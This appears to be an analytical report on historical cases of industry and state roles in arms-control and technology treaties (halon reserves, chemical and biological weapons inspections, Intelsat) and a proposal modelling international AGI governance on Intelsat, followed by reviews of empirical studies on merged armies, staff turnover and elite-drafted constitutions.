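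The Pentagon opened its reserve of ozone-depleting substances in Richmond, Virginia, on the day production ended. According to *History of the Army ODS Reserve* (US Department of Defense, 2020), each service owns its own stock, and an army office approves every issue to an army unit. A use qualifies only if it directly affects combat capability. Halon for a tank qualifies, but halon for a computer room does not, because civilian computer rooms need the same fire protection and have to get it some other way.

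This test kept out ordinary uses but did not stop military demand from lasting longer than planned. The Abrams tank has used up to 70% of the halon the army issues in a year. In 1997 the tank's managers declined to replace the halon in its engine compartment, so the army obtained another 211,000 pounds (96 tonnes) from other federal agencies. A year later they extended the tank's service life from 2020 to 2030. They agreed to convert the engine compartments only after this extension left the army 400,000 pounds short. In 2002 the army's own auditors recommended giving up 300,000 pounds, but they backed down after senior officers objected. The army now expects to need halon until 2050. A replacement exists for vehicle crew compartments, but the army considers it too expensive to fit to its older vehicles.

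The European Union set end dates instead. According to UNEP's *Report of the Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee* (2022), European armies had to remove halon hand extinguishers from vehicle crew compartments by the end of 2020. They had until 2035 for engine compartments and until 2040 for the last fixed systems in crew compartments, ships and submarines. Sweden planned to finish replacing halon 1301 in its armoured vehicles by the end of 2022. The deadlines only partly explain the move away from halon, because Sweden and Germany had begun testing alternatives in the mid-1990s.

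Armed forces have also taken part in the expert work. The 2022 committee included a member from Sweden's defence procurement agency, and engineers from a US Army research centre advised it. The committee estimated that halon 1301 would run out worldwide between 2030 and 2049. No armed force reported having too little halon to meet most of its expected needs, and at least one had a surplus. Civil aviation is in a weaker position. UNEP (2026) reports that the amount of halon in airliners is still growing and the models now in production will need it for at least another fifty years.

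### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed a way to check that nobody was turning useful chemicals into weapons, while still letting companies make them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Inspectors would need to enter private plants, which could expose information valuable to competitors.

In the 1960s the American chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war. Over the next two decades the industry's public image suffered badly, especially because of Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam. By 1990 companies were refusing to sell the army an ingredient for its new nerve gas shells. Helping with the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the industry a way to distance itself from chemical warfare.

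The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body for large American producers, helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules during the Reagan and Bush administrations. Its priorities were keeping the burden reasonable and protecting trade secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. The association tested the draft rules in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. Other governments ran their own trials.

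The final rules vary with the danger of the chemical, which negotiators sorted into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and chemicals very close to them; Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol; and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A plant that makes, processes or uses more than a set amount of a Schedule 2 chemical gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. A Schedule 3 plant gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors can set their instruments to recognise only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that a sample does not reveal a company's recipe. Plant staff may also cover equipment unrelated to the inspection.

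Even so, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets was unavoidable, though companies could limit the risk by preparing in advance. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that companies would lose secrets, judging by the American government's own trial inspections, and that as many as 8,000 firms might face new paperwork. Owners of smaller businesses raised similar worries in the Senate, but the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, said its members would not be affected.

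The large manufacturers had another reason to want ratification. Countries inside the treaty had agreed to restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The manufacturers' association estimated that staying out could put $600 million a year of American business at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. That was only about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but inspections would cost most companies little, and a vote against a chemical weapons ban would have looked terrible. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 to 26.

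Congress then weakened the rules for the United States alone. It allowed the President to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for analysis. Inspectors did not visit American companies until 2000, though they had been inspecting foreign competitors for some time. ICCA, the joint council of the world's chemical trade associations, has argued that controls should apply everywhere so that no country's firms gain an unfair advantage.

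The American armed forces had much more to give up than industry, with about 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents in store. But in 1985, years before the treaty, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of them, and the country's senior military officers supported ratification. The treaty also lets countries keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes, which include testing gas masks and other protective equipment. In 2023, the United States became the last country with a declared stockpile to finish destroying it.

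The industry inspections are harder to judge. They have become routine and companies have come to accept them, but they can't reveal much about a government that hides its weapons work in a military laboratory. The treaty has a stronger tool for that, the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though no government demanded one in the treaty's first quarter-century.

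### The collapse of the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add them. Inspection was harder than for chemical weapons. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, while someone with a small sample of anthrax can grow a dangerous quantity in days and then sterilise the fermenter, which can also be used to make vaccines.

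American drug companies, through their trade association PhRMA, accepted that inspectors might investigate a well-founded accusation but opposed routine or random visits. A company's most valuable secret might be a particular strain of microbe or the exact conditions in which it grew, and an expert could learn a good deal from the layout of a plant or a swab from a pipe. Companies also feared that the public would take any visit by weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt. Russian officials had visited Pfizer sites in the United States in 1994, under an agreement meant to settle doubts about the Soviet germ weapons programme, and the visits hardened the industry's opposition.

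Negotiators gave the companies much of what they asked for. Under the draft that chairman Tibor Tóth of Hungary presented in spring 2001, random visits would be short and announced two weeks ahead, and the host country would decide how much the visitors saw. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and companies' secrets at risk. American officials also worried that the protocol would undermine controls on exports to countries such as Iran, which wanted those controls abolished.

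National security here largely meant research on defence against germ weapons. Countries would have had to declare such programmes and accept visits to some of the sites. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs, and had planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. The government called the work defensive, but the officials responsible had their own reasons to keep visitors away whether or not it was.

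PhRMA's opposition hurt the protocol by encouraging officials who disliked it, making the Clinton administration cautious, and helping to produce a draft so mild that critics could fairly call it ineffective. I doubt the opposition was decisive, because European drug companies had similar objections and their governments still supported the protocol. President Clinton had endorsed some visits in 1998 against PhRMA's wishes. In December 2001 the Bush administration tried to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether, which it had no need to do if its main concern was trade secrets. Even if PhRMA had dropped its objections in the summer of 2001, the United States would very probably have rejected the draft.

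### What brought companies in

DuPont's record is a poor argument for including companies early. By 1986 it had been involved in ozone policy for twelve years and had spent most of them arguing for delay. Electronics companies mostly became involved after the treaty was signed, yet they gave up CFCs faster than refrigerator makers, who had much closer ties to the chemical producers. This was mainly because electronics companies could clean circuit boards without CFCs, and the solvent was a tiny part of their costs.

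Competition explains a little of the chemical companies' support for the chemical weapons treaty. Large exporters could handle the paperwork more easily than small firms, and they stood to lose sales to foreign rivals if the United States stayed out. But they wanted the same rules for everyone, not rules that hurt their competitors. Substitutes can't explain their support, since nobody was asking them to stop making their products.

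Companies in all three cases seem to have compared the treaty with what they expected to happen without it. DuPont expected harsher American regulation, and chemical exporters expected trade restrictions and bad publicity. Drug companies expected to carry on as before, and they did. Consulting the drug companies earlier would not have changed that comparison unless governments had also made sure they would lose money if the treaty failed, for example by restricting trade with countries that refused inspections.

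Early involvement helped more with the details of the rules. Diplomats could not have worked out on their own what an inspector needs to see in a chemical plant and what a company can safely cover up. The trials gave both sides evidence on these questions. Britain also ran practice inspections at drug plants and concluded that companies could protect their secrets, though the companies involved took part willingly. The American government never ran a comparable programme with its own drug industry, so PhRMA's fears went largely untested in the United States, where they mattered most.

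## Intelsat, 1962 to 1973, and the proposal to copy it for AI

The dispute over communications satellites was about who would own the technology, whereas chemical and drug companies expected to keep their plants whatever the treaties said about inspectors. In 1960 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) handled almost all international calls from the United States and had done some of the most important early research on satellites. That summer it told the government that it planned to build a global satellite system. Congress kept AT&T from owning the system but let it buy a large minority of the shares in the company that would build it. The United States then placed the satellites under an international body, Intelsat. It began with most of the votes in Intelsat and promised to renegotiate the terms within a few years. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for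 International AGI Governance*, argue that this history should be considered alongside the Manhattan Project as a model for governing AI.

### Three directors for AT&T

AT&T wanted to use satellites in medium orbits. These move across the sky, so the system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. This plan was probably the quickest way to provide satellite calls between the United States and Europe, where most of the traffic was. President Kennedy's government was losing the space race and wanted to impress developing countries, which AT&T had little commercial reason to serve. The Pentagon preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simple, even portable, ground stations.

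Officials argued during 1961 over who should own the system. The Defense Department favoured a private owner because it thought legislation for a public one would take too long. The Justice Department worried about monopoly, and the State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments. Congress chose a private company under government supervision, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*.

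Congress reserved half of Comsat's shares for telephone and telegraph companies, known as carriers, and left the other half to the public. Each group elected six directors, and the President appointed three. No carrier could vote for more than three directors, however many shares it held. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the industry, decided which carriers could buy shares. It could also make one carrier sell shares to another at a fair price.

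Comsat sold its first 10 million shares in June 1964 at $20 each. AT&T bought 2,895,750 of them for $58 million. This was about two-thirds of what it had bid for, and Time magazine reported that AT&T's executives were pleasantly surprised to get so many. The purchase gave AT&T 29% of the company and 58% of the carriers' half. Under ordinary majority voting, AT&T could have chosen all six carrier directors, but the Act limited it to three, a fifth of the board.

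AT&T was also both a customer of Comsat, leasing satellite circuits, and a competitor, laying undersea cables. David Acheson, a Comsat lawyer, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that managers began to confront this "ambiguous relationship" in about 1968, when another transatlantic cable was under discussion.

AT&T did not get the satellites it had wanted. Comsat ordered a geostationary satellite, Early Bird, from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, before AT&T owned any Comsat shares, and it went into service the next year. The government also pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over new cables wherever either would work. Any influence AT&T had over Comsat probably came more from the circuits it leased than from its three directors.

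### Why AT&T sold its shares

Another large carrier, International Telephone & Telegraph, left first. It sold 716,250 shares in 1968, and its two directors resigned (Comsat, 1969). By then the carriers' holding had dropped from 50% to about 38%. By 1973 the public shareholders were electing nine directors and the carriers three.

AT&T stayed in Comsat until satellites for calls within the United States created a sharper conflict. Comsat wanted to lease such satellites to AT&T and to join MCI and Lockheed in a business that would serve everyone else. In December 1972 the FCC allowed both plans but ordered AT&T to replace its three directors on Comsat's board with people who had never been connected with AT&T, according to Comsat (1973). If AT&T wanted to carry competitive services by satellite, it would also have to sell its Comsat shares within three years of starting domestic service. The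 FCC reasoned that the circumstances in which Congress had encouraged AT&T to invest in Comsat no longer applied, and that the two companies now had to deal with each other at arm's length.

AT&T could have kept the shares by giving up those services. Instead, it replaced its directors in May 1973 and sold all its shares to the public the same year. By 1977 all the carriers together held less than 1% of Comsat, according to Comsat (1978). AT&T lost its say in the company, but it kept its access to the service by continuing to lease satellites. Because Comsat's shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, AT&T could turn them into cash without relying on anyone in government to keep a promise.

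### A small club with a large American vote

Congress had told Comsat to work with other countries but had not said how. Within a month of the Act, American officials ruled out negotiating through the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. They talked to the Western Europeans instead, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. Both sides signed in August 1964, two years after the Act. According to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), the agreement took effect at once for 11 countries, including the Vatican.

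Members paid for the satellites, owned them and voted in proportion to their quotas, which negotiators based on estimates of telephone traffic. The Americans raised their share by counting long-distance domestic calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. MacAskill and Hadshar say that this share started at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but the two figures don't quite fit together. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the total, reducing all existing shares proportionally, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. A starting share of 61% would fit, since it would have fallen to 50.6%.

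Comsat cast the American vote and managed the system for all the members. It could win any ordinary decision by itself, because those needed only a majority of the votes cast. But it could not hold a valid meeting alone, and the official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required wider support for fourteen kinds of decision.

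One of the fourteen was the choice of satellite for the global network. The members in favour needed a combined vote at least 12.5 percentage points above that of the largest member, the United States, so nothing could pass without it. If the Americans had proposed a geostationary satellite and every European member had objected, the Americans would have been 4 points short even with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 8.5 points between them. But after sixty days of deadlock, the required margin dropped to 8.5 points, and those four countries could go ahead. If Japan had sided with the Europeans, the Americans would have needed at least one European vote, however long they waited. The sixty-day rule also covered budgets, contracts and launches for the first global system, but not the rates Intelsat charged. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

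### The promise to renegotiate

The Europeans accepted the American majority largely because it was supposed to be temporary. The agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which the members hoped to have in force by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement would last until something replaced it, so delay suited the Americans, who wanted to keep their majority as long as they could. The conference opened in February 1969. Members agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had proposed a compromise, and it took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

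The new terms did cut American power. Under the treaty's *Article IX*, as reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors on Intelsat's board split any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors regardless of their votes. On a board of 20, for example, any 17 governors could overrule the United States. It now needed three allies to block decisions it could once have vetoed alone.

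Comsat lost its position as manager more slowly. A Chilean engineer, Santiago Astrain, became secretary general in 1973 and took over the legal and administrative work, while Comsat went on running the satellites under contract until 1979.

The United States kept its promise in conditions that made breaking it unattractive. Everyone in 1964 had expected the American lead to shrink, and by the early 1970s France and Germany were building a satellite of their own. Members could leave on three months' notice. The Europeans therefore had more bargaining power when the promise fell due than when they received it. This is the reverse of Fearon's commitment problem, where a concession strengthens the side that might later break its word. The Americans still had strong leverage, because until 1979 Europe had no rocket that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. From 1965 American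 policy barred the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, though France and Germany did get an American rocket for theirs in 1974.

### Separate systems for soldiers and for the Soviet bloc

The Pentagon had planned to use the civilian satellites for everything except classified messages. For those, the 1962 Act let the government build separate systems to meet "unique governmental needs", and armed forces built their own. They also bought commercial services. In March 1973 the US Navy agreed to pay $27.9 million for two years' use of part of two satellites that Comsat was to put over the Atlantic and the Pacific, outside Intelsat, according to Comsat (1973). Military secrecy still hindered Intelsat, because American arms-export rules made it hard for an international organisation to obtain technical information from military programmes. But armed forces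 did not need a seat on Intelsat's governing committee, because they could go elsewhere for anything the committee refused.

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, which was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the world body that allocates radio frequencies. But the Soviet Union would have had few votes because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. It proposed a rival, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971. Intersputnik's *Establishment Agreement* let members use channels on Soviet satellites for free until the end of 1973. Intersputnik stayed small. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing, and had more than 100 member countries by 1977. It kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade, until regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took its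 business. Its members privatised it in 2001.

### Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The paper sets out a plan for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It includes a draft treaty for a body called "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not plan to take it further.

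The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal would leave Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, out of the founders so that China could join more easily later.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
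|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | None specified for non-members |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained large models without permission. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members.

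The United States could decide most matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company gets the work, what principles developers build into the AI, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. The draft does not explain whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they count, the nine founders together have 67%, and until other countries join, a single dissenting founder could block a major decision. If they don't count, and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States could make major decisions alone. It would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, if the 10% for countries in good standing carried votes, and 52 of 67, or about 78%, if it didn't. A summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which means the United States would need five others to agree. The draft treaty omits this requirement.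 Intelsat prevented its largest member from making such decisions alone by requiring a fixed number of points on top of that member's vote.

AI companies would have less say than AT&T had. They could buy equity and share in the profits but not vote or sit on the board. (Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would instead leave development to companies owned by investors around the world.) The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford, and own the resulting models. Members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved them and could check that the new model would be unable to automate much AI research.

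That would be a good offer for the winning contractor and a poor one for its rivals, who would lose the right to compete at the frontier. The winner might also have influence even without votes. Comsat kept running Intelsat's satellites for six years after the treaty ending its role as manager took effect, and a board of diplomats would probably depend at least as much on the people who train its models. MacAskill admits that bigger training runs would speed up AI development, but he would accept that in exchange for a project far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down when it needed to.

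### What the plan says about armed forces

The draft treaty has no explicit rule on members' own armed forces. The project's stated aim includes preventing "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI, and it would promise countries in good standing not to use AI to violate any nation's sovereignty. That promise would forbid using a model to invade a country, but would not clearly forbid using one for air defence, logistics or intelligence. Members would vote on when to deploy each model, but the draft does not say whether they could refuse it to a particular customer. MacAskill and Hadshar had suggested in 2025 that AI might one day monitor how people use a model well enough to stop armed forces from using it, but they called this far from certain.

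Intelsat could leave the question open because an army that disliked the civilian system could build another. The training ban would remove that option. A defence ministry that wanted its own frontier model would need the project's approval, or else have to buy access like any other customer. The Pentagon could accept this more easily than most defence ministries, since the United States would have a majority for ordinary decisions. The German or South Korean armed forces would depend on the board of a project in which their government held perhaps 2% of the equity.

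### Objections and replies

The military value of AI also makes it harder to share. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States might refuse to give other countries such technology, and that its export laws might prevent sharing even if it agreed. They reply that the project could begin with the Five Eyes alone, or give founders full technical access and later members less. The first reply doesn't apply to the 2026 plan, because four of its nine founders are outside the Five Eyes. A close alliance hasn't always been enough either, since Congress cut Britain off from atomic work in 1946.

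Governments were also in a stronger position in the 1960s. American agencies had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled every American rocket, whereas private companies now lead AI development and own almost all the chips. MacAskill and Hadshar expect governments to become more involved as costs and security worries grow. They add that America's allies have more to bargain with this time, because American AI developers rely on Dutch machinery and Taiwanese factories. The 2026 plan lists threats that allies could make to bring the United States in, including withholding chipmaking equipment. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats are very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

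The stakes are also far higher for AI. MacAskill and Hadshar put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth vastly more. They argue that this makes agreement easier, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. That gives countries a good reason to join, but the gains from breaking the agreement later would be just as large.

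Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) raises the worse possibility that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first AGI project could become powerful enough to govern the world in effect. Forethought proposes putting several democracies in charge, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. MacAskill still counts concentrated power among the main reasons to doubt the plan, along with slow and poor decisions, and is not confident that it would be better than well-regulated private development.

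The plan's safeguards are mostly aimed at the United States. Half of the computing power would be in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that shuts down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights, split them among the founders, and require two-thirds of the founders to agree to unlock them. A small country could use the switch to stop a model that the Americans had seized, but not to make them share it. The threat of a shutdown would no longer work once the Americans had a working copy somewhere else.

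The voting rules would be temporary, as Intelsat's were. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of reaching AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's interim agreement had no such deadline, but its members expected the American lead to shrink. AI that speeds up AI research could make the American lead in AI grow, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would be less willing to trade away its later influence if its dominance were growing. The draft treaty has no provision for who would run the project if the deadline passed without a deal.

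## What studies of many transitions find

Intelsat was a single case, like every other transfer of control described so far, and nobody can rerun it with AT&T or the Europeans treated differently. Economists and political scientists have tried to solve this problem by comparing many cases at once, such as thousands of Brazilian towns, 655 German companies or dozens of peace agreements. They have fairly good estimates of how much harm it does to lose skilled people. They know much less about whether a settlement lasts longer when it includes former rivals, because of how such settlements come about.

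### Selection bias

Comparing how long settlements lasted with and without the old rivals can mislead, because negotiators don't choose whom to include at random. They may bring rivals in where the sides already trust each other and peace was likely anyway, which would make inclusion look more effective than it is. Or they may do it only where neither side can win and peace is hardest to keep, which would make inclusion look less effective. Statisticians call this problem selection bias.

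Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 civil wars end, 50 in easy conditions, where peace lasts 70% of the time, and 50 in hard conditions, where it lasts 30% of the time. Suppose also that merging the rival armies has no effect on either rate. If negotiators merge the armies in 40 easy cases and 10 hard ones, peace lasts in 62% of the countries with merged armies and in 38% of the rest. Merging therefore looks very effective even though it had no effect. Now suppose that negotiators merge the armies in 40 hard cases and 10 easy ones, and that merging raises the chance of peace by 24 percentage points in both conditions. Peace then lasts in 62% of both groups, so the comparison shows no benefit from merging.

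Both patterns probably occur. Civil wars that ended in a negotiated settlement have restarted more often than those that one side won, and negotiators are the ones who propose sharing power. Renewed war is also common overall. Mason, who reviewed the research on how civil wars end, reports that about half of the countries that have had one since 1945 have had more than one.

Researchers can adjust for whatever they can measure, such as the length of a war or the presence of peacekeepers, but they can't measure how much two sides trusted each other before they signed a peace agreement. A better approach is to find cases where something close to chance, such as a very close election or a retirement age, decided who stayed and who left.

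### Merging rival armies

Sharing power after a civil war is dangerous for both sides. *Civil War Termination* (2013) models it as a lottery in which each side may gain full control of the government or be wiped out. Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel—Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, start from the rebels' risk that the government will break the deal. If rebels join the national army instead of disarming, they keep weapons and get some warning of what the government is planning, so they should be harder to cheat.

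Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie published the best-known evidence for power-sharing in 2003. They looked at 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and counted how many kinds of power each agreement divided: political, territorial, military and economic. The more kinds it divided, the longer peace tended to last. In a second study, of 16 settlements, peace was more likely to hold where the parties had fully carried out the military terms. They argued that handing over soldiers and commands is a sacrifice, so doing it shows that a side means to keep the peace.

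That argument is sensible, but it also shows why the evidence is weak. If only sincere parties carry out the terms, peace may last because they were sincere rather than because they merged their armies. Thirty-eight cases are also very few for a statistical model that has to adjust for several differences between wars at once. *The Missing Links Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumptions* reports that quantitative studies generally do find a correlation between merged armies and peace, but criticizes nearly all of them for treating every merger as equivalent.

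The exception was Glassmyer and Sambanis's study, which compared civil wars since 1945 and looked at how the mergers were structured. They found no sign that merging armies had made peace last longer on average. They blamed this mostly on poor design and incomplete implementation, so a good merger might still work. Their study has the same weakness as Hartzell and Hoddie's, though it probably skews the results the other way. Governments that had beaten the rebels had little reason to offer them commissions, so mergers would have been more common where the war had ended in a stalemate.

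In *United They Fall*, Krebs and Licklider (2016) abandoned large samples and examined eleven mergers of armies over four decades, including those in Zimbabwe, Lebanon, South Africa, Bosnia, Sudan and Burundi. They concluded that underlying political conditions decided both whether peace lasted and how well the armies merged. In a policy brief on the same research, *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War* (2016), they wrote that integration often accompanies lasting peace but "cannot take credit" for it. They also found that merging armies was not a major cause of renewed war.

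Krebs and Licklider addressed the selection problem more directly than the earlier studies, but their method relies on judging political conditions, which is hard to do separately from the outcome. Someone who knows that Mozambique stayed at peace for two decades after its settlement can easily believe that conditions there were favourable. With eleven cases and no agreed measure of those conditions, they could easily have missed a modest benefit from merging armies.

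Licklider has elsewhere called the statistical studies contradictory, which still seems fair. Nobody has shown that merging armies either keeps the peace or destroys it. A government considering a merger would do better to ask what it would cost, who would lose their jobs without it, and whether the commanders on both sides want it.

### Burundi's retirement rule

The narrower question of whether former enemies can work together once they share an army has a better answer. In Burundi's civil war, which lasted from 1993 to 2005, a mainly Tutsi army fought mainly Hutu rebels. The peace terms limited each ethnic group to half of the new force. Many political scientists would have expected such a quota to harden ethnic divisions by officially recording everyone's ethnicity.

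Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration*, studied soldiers from the old government army. Some had joined the integrated force, and others had left by the time of the interviews in summer 2007. Retirement ages helped determine who stayed. Soldiers just past the limit for their rank had to leave, while slightly younger men, who would otherwise have been much like them, could stay. Samii found that the men who served in the mixed army showed less prejudice than those who left, and that ethnicity did not appear to matter more to them. He also judged the army as a whole to be cohesive.

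The men who left the army had lost a salary and a career, while the men who stayed had kept both. Resentment over that loss, rather than a lack of contact with former enemies, may explain part of the difference. The comparison also applies mainly to soldiers close to retirement, in one army, about two years after the war. And a united army did not protect its members from politics. After a failed coup in 2015, Burundi's government drove out many officers who had come from the old force, and ten years of serving together had not given them a way to enforce the peace terms.

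### Brazilian schools after a change of mayor

Close elections allow a much larger test of what happens when new rulers replace the staff they inherit. In Brazil, towns run most public primary schools, and about 60% of those schools' heads are political appointees. About two-thirds of the teachers have passed a public examination and can't easily be dismissed, though the town can transfer them. The rest work on contracts.

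Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the mayor's party barely lost with towns where it barely won. This regression discontinuity design assumes that the result of a near-tied vote is almost a matter of luck. The sample had 2,500 towns in the 2008 elections and 3,114 in 2012, and the margin was under nine points in about 40% of them. Before the election, the two groups looked alike on all but one of 42 measures, and chance alone would produce about one such difference.

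| One year after the governing party narrowly lost | Schools run by the town | Other local schools |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new head | Up 28 percentage points | No significant change |
| Teachers new to the school | Up 11 percentage points | Up 1 point, not significant |
| Fourth-grade test scores | Down 0.08 standard deviations | No significant fall |
| Eighth-grade test scores | Down 0.05 standard deviations | No significant fall |

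The right-hand column is the most persuasive part because the other schools, mostly run by the state government, were in the same towns, with the same economy and new mayor, but the mayor couldn't change their staff. In the 2018 version of the paper, Akhtari and colleagues also rule out budget cuts as the cause, since the share of the budget going to education rose for a while. The fall in scores was about a third as large as the gain from some of the most successful school reforms, such as smaller classes. Parties of the left and right did similar damage.

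A change of party raised the share of schools with a new head by 39 percentage points in poorer towns and by 13 in richer ones. School heads in towns where the party changed had 1.8 years less experience on average than heads in the other towns, and fewer teachers had degrees. These differences did not account for the whole fall in scores. School staff in towns where the party changed also reported less teacher training, fewer meetings and weaker cooperation, so part of the loss seems to have come from breaking up teams, regardless of how good the replacements were.

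The study's main weakness is that its result may not hold in other countries. In *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, Gallegos (2023) reproduced the Brazilian result and found it generally robust, but found no effect on test scores using the same method in Chile. The two results would be consistent if Chilean mayors had less freedom to replace school staff. Otherwise, the Brazilian result may depend partly on conditions specific to Brazil. The Brazilian study's estimates for later years are also too imprecise to show how quickly schools recovered.

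Defeated incumbents also caused some of the upheaval. In *Turnover*, Toral used close elections to study what defeated Brazilian mayors did in their last months. They dismissed temporary employees and hired more permanent civil servants, and health services declined before the new mayor took office. A new mayor's promise to keep all staff could not have prevented that. Akhtari and colleagues compared staff lists from the year before the vote and the year after it, so some of the teachers they counted as leaving after the election may also have left in those months.

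### German firms that expelled their Jewish managers

After the Nazis took power in January 1933, large German companies began to force out managers of Jewish origin, and almost none remained by 1938. This was persecution, part of what led to the Holocaust, in which the Nazis murdered some of these managers, and it was nothing like a new government's decision about whom to keep. The expulsions are still evidence on the narrow question of what an organisation loses when skilled managers leave, because the firms expelled these people for their ancestry and not for their work.

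In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) collected data on all 655 German firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange in 1932. People of Jewish origin held nearly 16% of senior positions and were on average better educated and better connected than their colleagues. The 408 firms that had any Jewish managers lost 22% of their senior managers on average. Huber and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how share prices moved before and after January 1933 in firms with more Jewish managers and firms with fewer. The method assumes that share prices in the two groups would otherwise have kept moving together, as they had from 1929 until Hitler became chancellor.

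After that, shares in the average firm that had employed Jewish managers were worth about 10% less than those of firms that had not. The gap persisted until at least 1943, when the price data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5% and the return on assets by 4.1 percentage points. Huber and colleagues estimate the total loss in market value at about 1.8% of Germany's annual national product.

Share prices fell at firms where the expelled managers had made up a large part of the university-educated managers, or had supplied many of the firm's connections to other companies. The same fall did not occur at firms that lost mainly experience. By 1938 the firms had not made up for the lost education, connections or experience, so education and connections seem to have mattered more to a firm's value than experience did.

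The main weakness is that the Nazis were harming Jewish-linked businesses in many other ways at the same time. Huber and colleagues tested for several of these, including boycotts and Jewish shareholders, and their estimate hardly changed. Shares in firms that the public thought of as Jewish also followed a different pattern, falling only after 1935 and recovering by 1943, once non-Jews had taken the firms over. A general surge in antisemitism is therefore an unlikely explanation. Share prices may not have measured a firm's value well in a wartime dictatorship that interfered with its own stock market, but profits fell too.

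In both countries, staff were removed regardless of how well they did their jobs. A government that screened people individually might lose less. It would also lose less if it had replacements ready, which neither the mayors nor the German firms seem to have had.

### When the old elite writes the constitution

Keeping the old elite has drawbacks too, but they are harder to measure because staff lists don't record influence. One approach is to look at who wrote the constitution, since outgoing dictatorships often draft the one under which their successors will govern. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, list the devices these dictatorships use, including favourable electoral systems, appointed legislators, immunity from prosecution, friendly constitutional courts and a requirement for large majorities to pass any amendment.

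Chile had most of these. Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution provided for unelected senators and prevented presidents from freely dismissing the heads of the armed forces. Elected governments lived with both provisions from 1990 until 2005, and Pinochet remained commander of the army for eight of those years.

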